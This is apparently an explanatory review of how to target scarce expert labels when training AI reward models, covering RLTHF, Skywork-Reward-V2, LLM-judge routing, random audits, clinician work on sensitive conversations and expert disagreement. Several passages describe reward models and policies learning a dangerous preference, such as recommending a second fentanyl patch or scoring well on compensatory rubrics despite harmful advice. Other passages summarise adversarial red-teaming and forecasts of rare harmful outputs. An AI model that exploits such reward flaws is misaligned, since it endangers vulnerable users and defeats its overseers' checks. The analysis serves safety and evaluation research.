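*RLTHF*, a method from Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, first has GPT-4o label every pair using a short task description and some criteria. It then trains a reward model on those labels and scores the same pairs with it. It sorts the pairs by reward gap, which is the score of the answer GPT-4o picked minus the score of the other answer.

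The sorting is useful because a reward model learns patterns shared by many labels, and its scores contradict labels that break those patterns. Suppose GPT-4o usually picks cautious answers about opioids, but in one pair it picked the answer that suggests a second fentanyl patch. The reward model may score that answer 2 points below the other, which makes the gap −2 and puts the pair near the bottom of the list.

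The method marks two sharp bends in the curve of sorted gaps, an "elbow" near the top and a "knee" near the bottom. If the elbow is at a gap of 3, it treats the pairs like this:

| Position in the list | What happens to GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|
| Above the elbow (gap over 3) | The method keeps it and trains on it |
| Between the elbow and the knee | The method keeps some and leaves out the rest, and nobody checks them |
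| Below the knee, down to a gap of −3 | People replace it, starting from −3, until the round's labels run out |
| Gap below −3 | The method reverses it without asking anyone |

The method reverses the lowest-ranked labels because the reward model's scores contradict them as strongly as they support the highest-ranked ones. A person would probably agree with the reversal.

The researchers' reason for skipping the middle is less convincing. They expect GPT-4o to be right just over half the time there and conclude that human labels would be inefficient. But if GPT-4o is right 55% of the time, a perfect human label is 45 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's. Where GPT-4o is right only 30% of the time, reversing its label is right 70% of the time, so a perfect human label adds only 30 points. By this measure, people should label the middle first. A better reason to skip it is that many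 of these pairs probably contain two equally good answers, or answers that people disagree about, and the method can leave them out.

The next reward model trains on the human labels and the trusted AI labels. The method repeats each human label four times so that the AI labels don't outweigh it. It also leaves out a buffer of doubtful pairs above the knee, and this buffer starts wide and narrows in later rounds. The cycle runs on a random quarter of the dataset, and people label 4% of that quarter in each round. The final reward model then labels the full dataset.

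### What 6% of the labels achieved

The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. They measured how often the reward model picked the preferred answer in new pairs.

| Dataset | GPT-4o's labels alone | With targeted human labels | Share of pairs labelled by people | Approximate number of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 74.7% | 89.6% | 6% | 9,700 |
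| TL;DR | 78.8% | 88.0% | 7% | 6,500 |

Six or seven percent of a large dataset is still far more than the team's budget of 1,000 labels. That budget would cover about one round on TL;DR, which takes 930 labels. In a separate run that started from GPT-4o mini's weaker labels, the first round on TL;DR raised accuracy from 74.7% to 78.1%.

For comparison, the researchers put the same number of human labels on random pairs and used GPT-4o's labels for the rest. Per human label, the targeted method gained 15.9 times as much accuracy on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR, which implies that random labels gained only one or two points. This is about what one would expect, because if GPT-4o mislabels a quarter of the pairs, relabelling a random 6% corrects only 1.5% of all labels.

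However, targeting can't explain the whole difference, because new labels on 6% of the pairs can directly correct at most 6% of them. The researchers ran ablations, removing parts of the method, to measure how much the parts other than targeting contribute. These runs also started from GPT-4o mini's labels, and the figures are accuracies after five rounds.

| Version | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
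| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Targeted human labels, but no repetition or buffer | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Targeted human labels barely helped until the method also repeated them and left out doubtful AI labels. The random baseline mixed human labels with GPT-4o's without doing either. Random labels might do much better with the same treatment, so the 15.9-fold figure does not show the effect of targeting alone.

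Collecting the labels over several rounds instead of all at once improved results by up to 4.2 points. Very small batches brought no clear further benefit, and the researchers suggest using two batches or a similarly small number. For the team, that could mean two rounds of 500 labels.

The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with DPO on each version of the labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each policy's answers with those of the same model before DPO.

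| Source of labels | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o and random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On TL;DR, GPT-4o's labels alone came within a point of full human labelling, so there was little for people to fix. The researchers attribute RLTHF's lead over full human labelling to cleaner data. An AI judge may also favour policies trained on a consistent model's labels.

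### Where the "human" labels came from

When the method required a human label in these experiments, the researchers took one from the existing dataset instead of asking a person. According to an appendix of *RLTHF*, they had already trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that its scores contradicted. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR. They used the resulting labels as the ground truth in every experiment, including the "all human labels" baseline.

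The researchers altered the labels because both datasets contain many careless ones, and a method that seeks out suspicious pairs will find a lot of them. They also found that DPO worked better with the altered labels, with a win rate of 55.7% on HH-RLHF instead of 51.0%. But an AI judge decided those wins too, and a reward model can't distinguish a careless label from a minority opinion.

As a result, the simulated people never get tired and rarely contradict the pattern a reward model found in their labels. If 60% of doctors would tell the father that he is dying and 40% would wait, the alteration would tend to make the 40%'s labels count as mistakes. The experiment is good evidence that a few thousand labels can recover a consistent set of preferences from an AI's rough version of it. It provides little evidence about experts who disagree, and none about how long they would need to label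 the suspect pairs.

### Human labels as examples for the AI

*Skywork-Reward-V2*, whose 2026 revision is titled *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, used real annotators. Researchers at the Chinese company Skywork AI collected 40 million response pairs from public datasets, most of them with AI-written text, and set out to correct the labels.

In each of eight rounds, annotators checked a set of pairs. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. The researchers trained a reward model on AI labels and tested it on the human ones. For each human-labelled pair, the system fetched similar pairs from the unchecked pool. It fetched eight if the reward model had picked the wrong answer. If the model had picked the right answer with probability p, the system fetched 8(1 − p) pairs, rounded up, which is four pairs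 at 60% and one at 95%.

A group of AI models labelled the fetched pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs in their instructions as examples. One doctor's verdict on the second fentanyl patch could therefore direct the search towards other questions about medication and also serve as an example for the AI models judging them.

Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. A second stage extended the corrections to tens of millions of pairs without further human labels. The final training set contained 26 million pairs.

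Several ablations measure how much human input helped, using average scores on reward-model benchmarks. In the first round, filtering new pairs with AI labels alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3 over the starting model. Giving the AI models human-labelled examples added 0.9. After eight rounds, the process with human guidance reached 83.0, compared with 74.5 for a version that used only AI models and the reward model.

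The annotators' working conditions also made a large difference. The researchers gave annotators three similar sets of pairs to check under different conditions.

| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reward model, no new labels | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and the full rules | 74.2 | 3.2 |

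The three sets could differ by up to 0.6 points for unrelated reasons, so the quick human labels may have added nothing. A team that asks doctors only for a quick choice on each pair could waste most of their expertise.

These annotators weren't scarce experts, though. For prompts that needed specialist knowledge, the researchers used AI models with tools because they considered experts too expensive. They also prioritized clear, factual pairs and discarded pairs that an annotator couldn't decide. Their results support careful human checking but provide almost no evidence about contested prompts. The ablations also don't compare pairs that resemble the reward model's errors with pairs chosen at random, so it's unclear whether searching for those pairs helps.

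### Asking a stronger judge

A second AI system can serve as the expert. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a fast reward model to judge most pairs and DeepSeek-R1, a slower model that reasons before it answers, to judge the rest.

For each pair, their reward model estimates the gap between the answers and how far the pair lies from anything in the training data. Only this distance triggers a call. Like BALD, the method therefore targets reducible uncertainty rather than irreducible variation, but it needs only one model and one pass.

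Xu and colleagues compared these calls with the same number of calls on random pairs. RM-Bench, one of their tests, checks whether a reward model can spot small content errors when the response containing them has the more appealing style.

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
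| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

With 2% of pairs sent, the closest figure to the team's 1%, choosing by uncertainty scored only 0.2 points higher than choosing at random. Each call in this test corrects one pair without training the reward model, so expert labels that feed back into training could do more. Most of the improvement came in mathematics and code. The safety results differed between the two benchmarks. With more than 40% of pairs sent, choosing by uncertainty scored 92.7% on RM-Bench, compared with 91.6% for random choice, but on the original RewardBench it scored 90.0%, compared with 91.6% for random choice.

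The effect on trained policies was small. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when the most uncertain 18% of pairs went to the judge, and 28.5% when about as many random pairs did. The uncertain pairs in the RewardBench test also took the judge 16% to 70% more time than random ones. Experts would probably slow down on them too, so they could label fewer. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to people, but they didn't test this.

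### When a model's confidence misleads it

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, used GRPO to train models on mathematics problems with labels taken from the models' own answers. Each model attempted a problem eight times, and its most common answer counted as correct. Accuracy improved for a while and then collapsed. When the most common answer was wrong, training made the model more likely to repeat it, so the votes became less accurate as training went on. The collapse disappeared when the researchers left out the problems where the vote was wrong.

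They then obtained the true answers to 20% of the problems and compared ways of choosing those problems. The figures are average percentages on six mathematics tests for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

| Problems with true answers | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% with the most divided votes | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
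| 20% with the most harmful votes | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20% chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Requesting correct answers where the policy was most uncertain did about as well as requesting them at random, and neither clearly beat requesting none. An example shows why uncertainty is a poor guide. Suppose seven attempts give the answer 12 and one gives 15, and 15 is correct. Training on the majority vote rewards the seven wrong attempts and penalises the right one, the opposite of what training on the correct answer would do. No vote among eight attempts can mislead training more, but a rule that selects divided votes will usually miss this case because a 7–1 vote appears confident.

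Wang and colleagues measure this harm as the distance between the advantages the vote produces and those the true answer would produce. With eight attempts, the distance is 5.66 in the 7–1 example. It is 0 if the majority is right, and 2.83 if the vote is divided and every attempt is wrong, since the true answer then gives the policy nothing to learn from. Calculating the distance requires the true answer, so their method, CARE, trains two small classifiers to predict the distance from the policy's attempts and internal activity.

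CARE keeps the 10% to 25% of votes that it rates as most reliable, buys answers to the problems with the largest predicted distance, and drops the rest. Dropping the rest probably accounts for much of its success. The version that used the real distances had better information but did worse than CARE because it kept training on every remaining vote. The simpler methods also improved when the researchers removed all the problems for which they had not bought answers. In RLTHF, too, human labels had little effect until the method left out doubtful AI labels.

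These experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters and covered only mathematics and logic puzzles. Each human label was a correct answer that a program could use to check every attempt at a problem, so the results apply more readily to a doctor's rubric than to a single preference label.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) made an early attempt to work out the best mix of good and cheap labels. They used simple questions with two possible labels, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is right. A good label cost one unit of money, and a cheap label from a very small model cost a tenth of that. They trained Llama-3 8B first on the cheap labels and then on the good ones.

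| Budget, in good labels | Best mix | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | Only cheap labels | 70% |
| 257 | 90% cheap labels | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% cheap labels | 82% |
| 4,097 | Only good labels | 87% |

A small budget bought too few good labels to teach the model the task. With a large budget, there were enough good labels that adding cheap ones only introduced errors. At an intermediate budget of 257 units, the best plan was to spend about half on each kind. Using the model's uncertainty to choose which examples got good labels raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at that budget but made no difference at the others.

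The team's 1,000 expert labels would fall near the point where good labels start to give better results, but the exact budgets don't transfer because the models had already learned much of the material tested before this training. Larger models needed fewer good labels, and ten examples were enough for GPT-4o mini to reach 92% on MMLU. The mixed plan also mattered less when the cheap labels were better, since those labels did well on their own.

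At Mercor's average rate, a five-minute expert label costs more than 700 times as much as an AI label, so AI labels are now almost free and their main drawback is the harm their mistakes do. In an ablation of *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncorrected pairs to the starting data brought almost no improvement. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 290,000 corrected pairs, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

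Skywork's researchers give a sample budget of $50,000, half of which buys 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each. The same $25,000 would buy about 3,500 expert labels. The researchers recommend around 100,000 human labels for a strong general reward model, which would cost about $700,000 at expert prices. Most teams would need ordinary annotators for the bulk of the human labels and could use experts only for subjects that require them.

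### Mistakes that nobody checks

Suppose GPT-4o prefers practical-sounding medical advice on many prompts, including the one about the second fentanyl patch. A reward model trained on its labels learns the same preference and gives the patch answer a high score. The pair then goes to the top of RLTHF's list, and the method uses the wrong label to train the next reward model. RLTHF would be more likely to catch the mistake if GPT-4o made it only once, because the label would then stand out against the others.

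The other methods can miss mistakes in similar ways. In its automatic stage, Skywork's system keeps any label that the current reward model agrees with. Xu and colleagues never send a pair to the judge if it resembles the training data, even if the labels in that data were wrong. A different AI labeller can catch some of these mistakes, but only those it doesn't make itself. Jha's finding that three AI judges all sided with crowdworkers more often than with experts suggests that AI labellers could share many mistakes.

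The missed errors can add up even when they are rare. Suppose GPT-4o and the reward model agree on 95,000 of the team's pairs and disagree on 5,000. If 2% of the agreed labels and 40% of the disputed ones are wrong, an expert label on a disputed pair is 20 times as likely to correct a mistake, which is a strong argument for targeting. But the agreed pairs contain 1,900 mistakes and the disputed ones 2,000, so nearly half of the mistakes are in pairs that no expert will see.

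### How large a random audit must be

The usual way to find mistakes that the AI labeller and the reward model share is a random audit, in which experts label a random sample of the pairs that the system would otherwise accept. The audit can reveal these mistakes because it doesn't rely on the system's confidence.

If a fraction e of the accepted labels is wrong, a random sample of n of them contains at least one mistake with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. The sample needs about 3/e labels for a 95% chance of including a mistake.

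| Share of accepted labels with the mistake | Expert labels for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

By the same arithmetic, if 300 audited labels contain no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1%, which still allows up to 950 wrong labels among 95,000. RLTHF includes a small check in which people look at fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, all from the top of the list. In HH-RLHF that is fewer than 161 pairs, so finding no mistakes would at best rule out error rates above about 1.8%. A check of this size is enough to discover that GPT-4o has misunderstood the task, but not to find rarer mistakes.

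Auditing 300 accepted labels would take 30% of the team's budget and would probably find any kind of mistake that affects at least 1% of them. It would be very unlikely to find any of ten dangerous prompts in 100,000. That would require about 30,000 labels, so the team has to search for those prompts deliberately.

Estimating an error rate takes more labels than finding a single mistake. If the true rate is around 10%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 labels, and estimating it to within 2 points takes about 860.

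Skywork's researchers had people judge random samples of pairs that the automatic stage had processed. People agreed with 86% of the labels it had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. The resulting reward models were still the best open ones of their time, which suggests that training can tolerate many scattered errors. But a consistent error about opioids would be more dangerous, even at a much lower rate.

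Some of those rejections were probably differences of taste. The two experts in MultiPref disagreed on half of their pairs, so if the team counts every disagreement as a mistake, it won't notice a serious problem that affects 1% of labels. The experts should mark false or dangerous claims separately from ordinary preferences, and a second expert should confirm each one. This adds little to the cost because there will be few to confirm.

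A confirmed mistake is worth following up because shared mistakes tend to come in groups. If the team finds the fentanyl answer in the audit, it can fetch similar pairs, as Skywork's system does, and have a doctor check a few dozen of them. The team should also keep the audit labels out of training so that it can test every new reward model on the same 300 pairs without paying experts again.

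## Experts on rare, high-stakes prompts

A random audit will probably miss ten dangerous prompts in 100,000. Some companies instead send their experts straight to rare, high-risk cases. OpenAI has clinicians work on conversations about suicide and psychosis, and Google has policy experts judge suspicious advertisements. Both report large improvements, but neither tested whether the same expert time would have achieved more on other prompts. The experts also disagree about many of these cases.

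### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is high-stakes and the policy gives a dangerous answer to 5% of those. One random prompt in 20,000 leads to a dangerous answer, so experts would have to judge answers to about 60,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If every prompt comes from a pool of high-stakes ones, 59 are enough. At five minutes per answer and Mercor's average rate, judging the random prompts costs about $430,000 and judging the high-stakes ones about $420.

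Real rates can be even lower. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 1,000 messages has about a 39% chance of including any of the first kind and a 10% chance of including any of the second. Yet 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is roughly 1.2 million people a week according to *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026).

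Judging one answer per prompt can still miss a failure, because the policy may answer the same prompt safely a hundred times and then dangerously. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. The paper uses the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger set of prompts. In the paper's model, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

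Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces a dangerous answer once in a million tries, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 13.8 and 9.2, so having ten times as many prompts multiplies the figure by two-thirds. If that pattern holds for two more tenfold increases, the figure for the worst of 100,000 prompts is 4.1, a probability of about 1.7%. A test that sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have found no dangerous answers.

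Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecast depends on the ten highest probabilities in the test, and it assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones people will send.

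The method could also save expert time. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, or a key word in it, rather than having someone read the answers. A doctor could write a sentence recommending a second fentanyl patch, and the team could calculate its probability for all 100,000 prompts and send the doctor the prompts where it was most likely. This would miss some prompts, because the model can give the same advice in many different words.

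### Finding the prompts

A team can find high-stakes prompts by filtering real traffic. Suppose 100 of its 100,000 prompts are high-stakes, and a filter catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the others. Only about one in twelve of the 1,089 flagged prompts is high-stakes. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Someone must sort the flagged prompts, but this takes less time than judging answers, and ordinary annotators can probably do much of it.

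The ten prompts that the filter missed are a bigger problem. They are probably worded indirectly, which the policy may also misread. If the policy fails on 5% of the flagged high-stakes prompts and half of the missed ones, it fails on 4.5 of the 90 and 5 of the 10. The flagged pool then contains 90% of the high-stakes prompts but less than half of the failures.

*Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios* (2024) gives examples of both missed harm and false alarms. One classifier marked "I've lived everything I want to live" as harmless, and another flagged the harmless message "Well, I did the thing" as self-harm. Errors were somewhat more evenly spread across categories when training messages were chosen from clusters of similar messages than when they were chosen at random.

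Some dangers don't appear in any single message. A question about leftover patches looks ordinary until one reads what the same person wrote the day before. A filter that reads one message at a time would leave such cases out of the pool. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a separate model now writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations.

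The alternative is to write the prompts. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) is an early example of deliberately searching for failures. Ziegler and colleagues aimed to avoid even a single catastrophic failure in use. A language model continued stories, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which someone got injured. People tried to write continuations that included an injury but that the classifier would accept, sometimes using software that helped them rewrite the text. A program also paraphrased earlier examples. The researchers trained the classifier on the results and attacked it again. This method puts human effort where the classifier is weakest, but it can only find failures that the attackers think of.

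Written prompts can also differ from real ones in ways their writers don't intend. Bentley and colleagues had language models play users at different levels of suicide risk in 90 conversations with chatbots. Clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' communication at 2.9 out of 5 on average. Their ratings of suicide risk matched the intended level 72% of the time, and nearly all the mismatches were ratings below that level. A set of prompts produced this way may contain fewer severe cases than its labels indicate.

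### OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI reported on several months of work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. The participants wrote ideal answers to prompts about mental health, analysed the model's answers, rated the safety of answers from different models and advised on the overall approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to how the model should and should not behave in sensitive conversations, and used them to train and test it.

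Psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed more than 1,800 answers to difficult prompts, comparing the updated GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o. The other results compare the updated GPT-5 with the August version.

| Subject | Weekly users affected | Fewer undesired answers, by clinicians' ratings | Score on automated test | Estimated fall in undesired answers in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
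| Psychosis and mania | 0.07% | 39% | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 52% | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.15% | 42% | 50% to 97% | 80% |

The report compares model versions, but it has no comparison group in which the clinicians worked on other prompts. It also doesn't separate the effect of the clinicians' answers and ratings from that of the guides or other changes to the model.

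OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) allows a rough check of whether the clinicians' work helped, because it includes subjects they did not focus on. Scores on two self-harm tests rose from 87% to 93% and from 81% to 89%. But scores also rose from 79% to 91% on sexually exploitative content and from 72% to 80% on non-violent illicit activity, so the self-harm gains could be part of a general improvement. The gains on mental health and emotional reliance were several times larger than on any other subject, which makes it more likely that the targeted work helped there.

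Even those gains are probably overstated. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the old model started with a low score. A new model would probably do better on such a test without any expert help, because it wouldn't fail on exactly the same cases.

A fair test would train two copies of a model with equal expert time, one on high-stakes prompts and the other on a random sample, and compare them on new prompts of both kinds. If the failure rates on high-stakes prompts were 5% and 2.5%, the test would need about 900 judged answers from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than the small team's whole budget, but about as many answers as OpenAI's clinicians reviewed.

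In May 2026, OpenAI reported further gains in conversations where the danger becomes clear only gradually. In long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the risk was spread over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. These figures again come from OpenAI's own before-and-after tests on conversations designed to be difficult, and they reflect new software as well as training.

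Outside testing found continuing problems in a related product, ChatGPT Health, which launched in January 2026. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* reports on a *Nature Medicine* study, led by researchers at Mount Sinai in New York, which found that the product showed crisis alerts inconsistently, even when users described specific plans for self-harm. The study doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures, because it tested a different product, but a model can improve on average and still fail seriously in particular cases.

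### Rubrics that experts write once

In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, experts write rubrics instead of labelling pairs. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote 48,562 separate criteria for 5,000 conversations. A language model checks each new answer against these criteria.

Some criteria cover many conversations. *Medmarks* describes a subset for which several physicians checked 34 criteria for critical behaviours, such as sending someone to emergency care. These criteria apply to 3,671 conversations, an average of more than 100 each. Similarly, a rule against advising a second patch without medical advice would apply to every conversation about patches.

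Because the criteria are added together, a dangerous answer can outscore a safe one. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese counterpart, describes the scoring as compensatory, meaning that good points can make up for bad ones. Suppose a rubric for the son's question offers 25 points for kindness, clarity and useful advice, and takes away 10 for suggesting a second patch. An answer that earns all 25 but suggests the patch would score 15, ahead of a harmless but thin answer with 12. A policy trained on these scores would learn to give answers like the dangerous one.

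VERA-MH, the suicide-risk test that Bentley and colleagues evaluated, avoids this problem. It rates each chatbot on five aspects of safety and bases each rating on the most severe finding for that aspect, so a warm and detailed answer can't make up for failing to give a crisis number.

Averages also hide rare failures across conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, notes that leading models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year. Their worst-case performance was still a third lower than their average, and they remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

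A successor, HealthBench Professional, appeared in April 2026 and uses real conversations between clinicians and AI. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reports that at least three physicians reviewed every example, in three phases. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 outperformed doctors on this benchmark, even though the doctors had unlimited time and web access. If models can write better answers than a single doctor, one doctor's quick verdict is a doubtful standard for training them. The budget is probably better spent on a rule that several doctors have reviewed.

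Both versions of HealthBench are tests. They show how to record expert judgement so that others can reuse it, but not whether training on high-stakes prompts works better than training on a broad sample.

### Google's experiment with unsafe advertisements

Krause and Chang (2025) make the most striking claim of savings, in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*. Their team at Google trained models to recognise ads that break Google's policies. The task resembles the search for high-stakes prompts because violations are rare. For example, fewer than 1% of ads in real traffic are clickbait, though clickbait is much less harmful than bad medical advice.

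A language model first labels a large set of ads as clickbait or harmless, based on a written description. A program then groups the ads in each category by similarity. To find ads that confuse the model, the program looks where a clickbait group overlaps with a harmless one and picks out pairs of very similar ads with different labels. It sends these pairs to experts. If the budget is short, it prioritizes pairs that cover more of the range of ads, to avoid finding the same confusion repeatedly.

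The team randomly splits the experts' labels into a training set and a test set. It retrains the model, measures its agreement with the experts, and repeats the process until the model agrees with the experts as much as they agree with each other, or stops improving. In the experiments, improvement stopped after five or six rounds.

The comparison models learned from about 100,000 crowdsourced labels. The figures below are Cohen's kappa between each model and the experts, where 1 is perfect agreement.

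| Task | Model size | Crowd labels | Curated expert labels | Agreement among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1.8 billion | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Easier | 3.25 billion | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Harder | 1.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

With the larger model, a few hundred expert labels clearly beat 100,000 crowd labels. The smaller model only matched its earlier result, so it probably couldn't learn the finer distinctions in the experts' labels. Krause and Chang report that production systems with larger models cut the amount of data by a factor of up to 10,000.

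The saving in expert work is smaller than it looks. For the easier task, pairs of experts rated about 400 training ads and 250 test ads. If two experts rated every ad, they made about 1,300 judgements, more than the small team's whole budget.

The experiment also lacks a group in which experts labelled random ads. The curated and crowd sets differed in how the program chose the ads, in label quality and in category balance, with violations making up about 40% of the curated ads and about 5% of the crowd's. Label quality could explain much of the gain, because the crowd's agreement with the experts was only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one, and balance could explain some of it too. A random 400 ads from the crowd's data would include only about 20 violations, so the most useful missing comparison is a random set with the same balance as the curated set.

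The test ads were selected the same way as the training ads, so the results measure how well the models handle confusing ads. The gain on ordinary traffic could be smaller. The method can also miss a violation that the first model confidently labels as harmless, if the violation doesn't resemble anything the model labels as clickbait. The methods that send people an AI labeller's likely mistakes have the same weakness.

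Krause and Chang found that a small curated set reliably beats crowd labels only when expert agreement is above 0.8. This isn't a sharp limit, since expert agreement on the harder task was 0.78 and the larger model still showed a gain. But it helps identify which hard examples are worth paying experts to label. Like the pair with the second fentanyl patch, the useful ads confused the model, but experts could mostly agree about them.

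### When experts disagree about danger

Many high-stakes prompts don't meet that standard. OpenAI's clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If there is a right verdict and the clinicians err independently and at the same rate, 74% agreement, the midpoint of that range, means that each is right about 85% of the time and a majority of three about 94%. That estimate doesn't hold if the clinicians disagree because they use different criteria.

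*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 60,896 verdicts by physicians on whether answers met HealthBench's criteria. Physicians gave conflicting verdicts in 22.5% of cases overall. Conflict was slightly more common for emergency referrals (25.8%) and more common still for decisions about asking for more information (30.0%).

Missing information predicted disagreement better than medical uncertainty did. When a prompt left out important facts or was ambiguous, physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases. When the medical question itself had no clear answer, they disagreed in 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% for prompts with no uncertainty. Doctors can apparently agree on how an answer should handle an open question if they know the facts of the case. But the effect explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and nearly all the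 cases had just two graders.

Psychiatrists seem more divided. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers about mental health on eight scales, after training together for 90 minutes. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's rating ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Ratings varied more for answers about suicide and self-harm than for those about ADHD, and most for answers that might reinforce hallucinations.

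Much of this disagreement had a consistent direction. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 out of 5 for respecting the limits of an AI's role, including nearly all of those that a colleague gave a 4. In interviews, one of the three psychiatrists prioritised safety, another prioritised keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context. Someone therefore has to decide what the chatbot's role is before buying more ratings.

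Suppose the son writes, "I can't do this anymore. I just want it to be over." He may be talking about his father's suffering or about his own life. One psychiatrist may want the chatbot to give a crisis number immediately, while another may worry that this would end the conversation. If each labels 500 such prompts by their own standard, the reward model learns an average that neither would use. If there is a written rule, for example that the chatbot should ask directly whether he is thinking of suicide, the experts can judge whether an answer follows that rule.

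Bentley and colleagues give some evidence that specific rules help. Six clinicians rated chatbots using a form with 30 defined items, such as whether the chatbot asked a clear question about suicidal thoughts. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.77, compared with a pooled 0.15 for the three psychiatrists. The comparison is loose because the clinicians used a different scale, received feedback during the study and all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test. They also still had serious conflicts, with one clinician choosing the best rating and another the worst in 28% of disagreements.

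A good form also makes cheap labels more useful. Four AI judges using the same form had agreement of 0.77 to 0.82 with the clinicians' consensus. They still missed 15% to 23% of the ratings that the consensus placed in the most harmful category, so experts would have to keep checking their work. High agreement also doesn't prove that the rule is right, since people can apply a bad rule consistently.

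Jafari and colleagues instead use their results to recommend training methods that preserve disagreement among experts. This makes sense when several kinds of answer are safe. But when the son writes that he wants it to be over, the chatbot has to choose a response, and predicting that experts are split doesn't tell it which one to choose. A team could ask experts to argue for their preferred rules on a few dozen cases, choose a rule with advice from people who have been in such crises, and use the remaining labels to check how well the chatbot follows it.

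### The cost of too much caution

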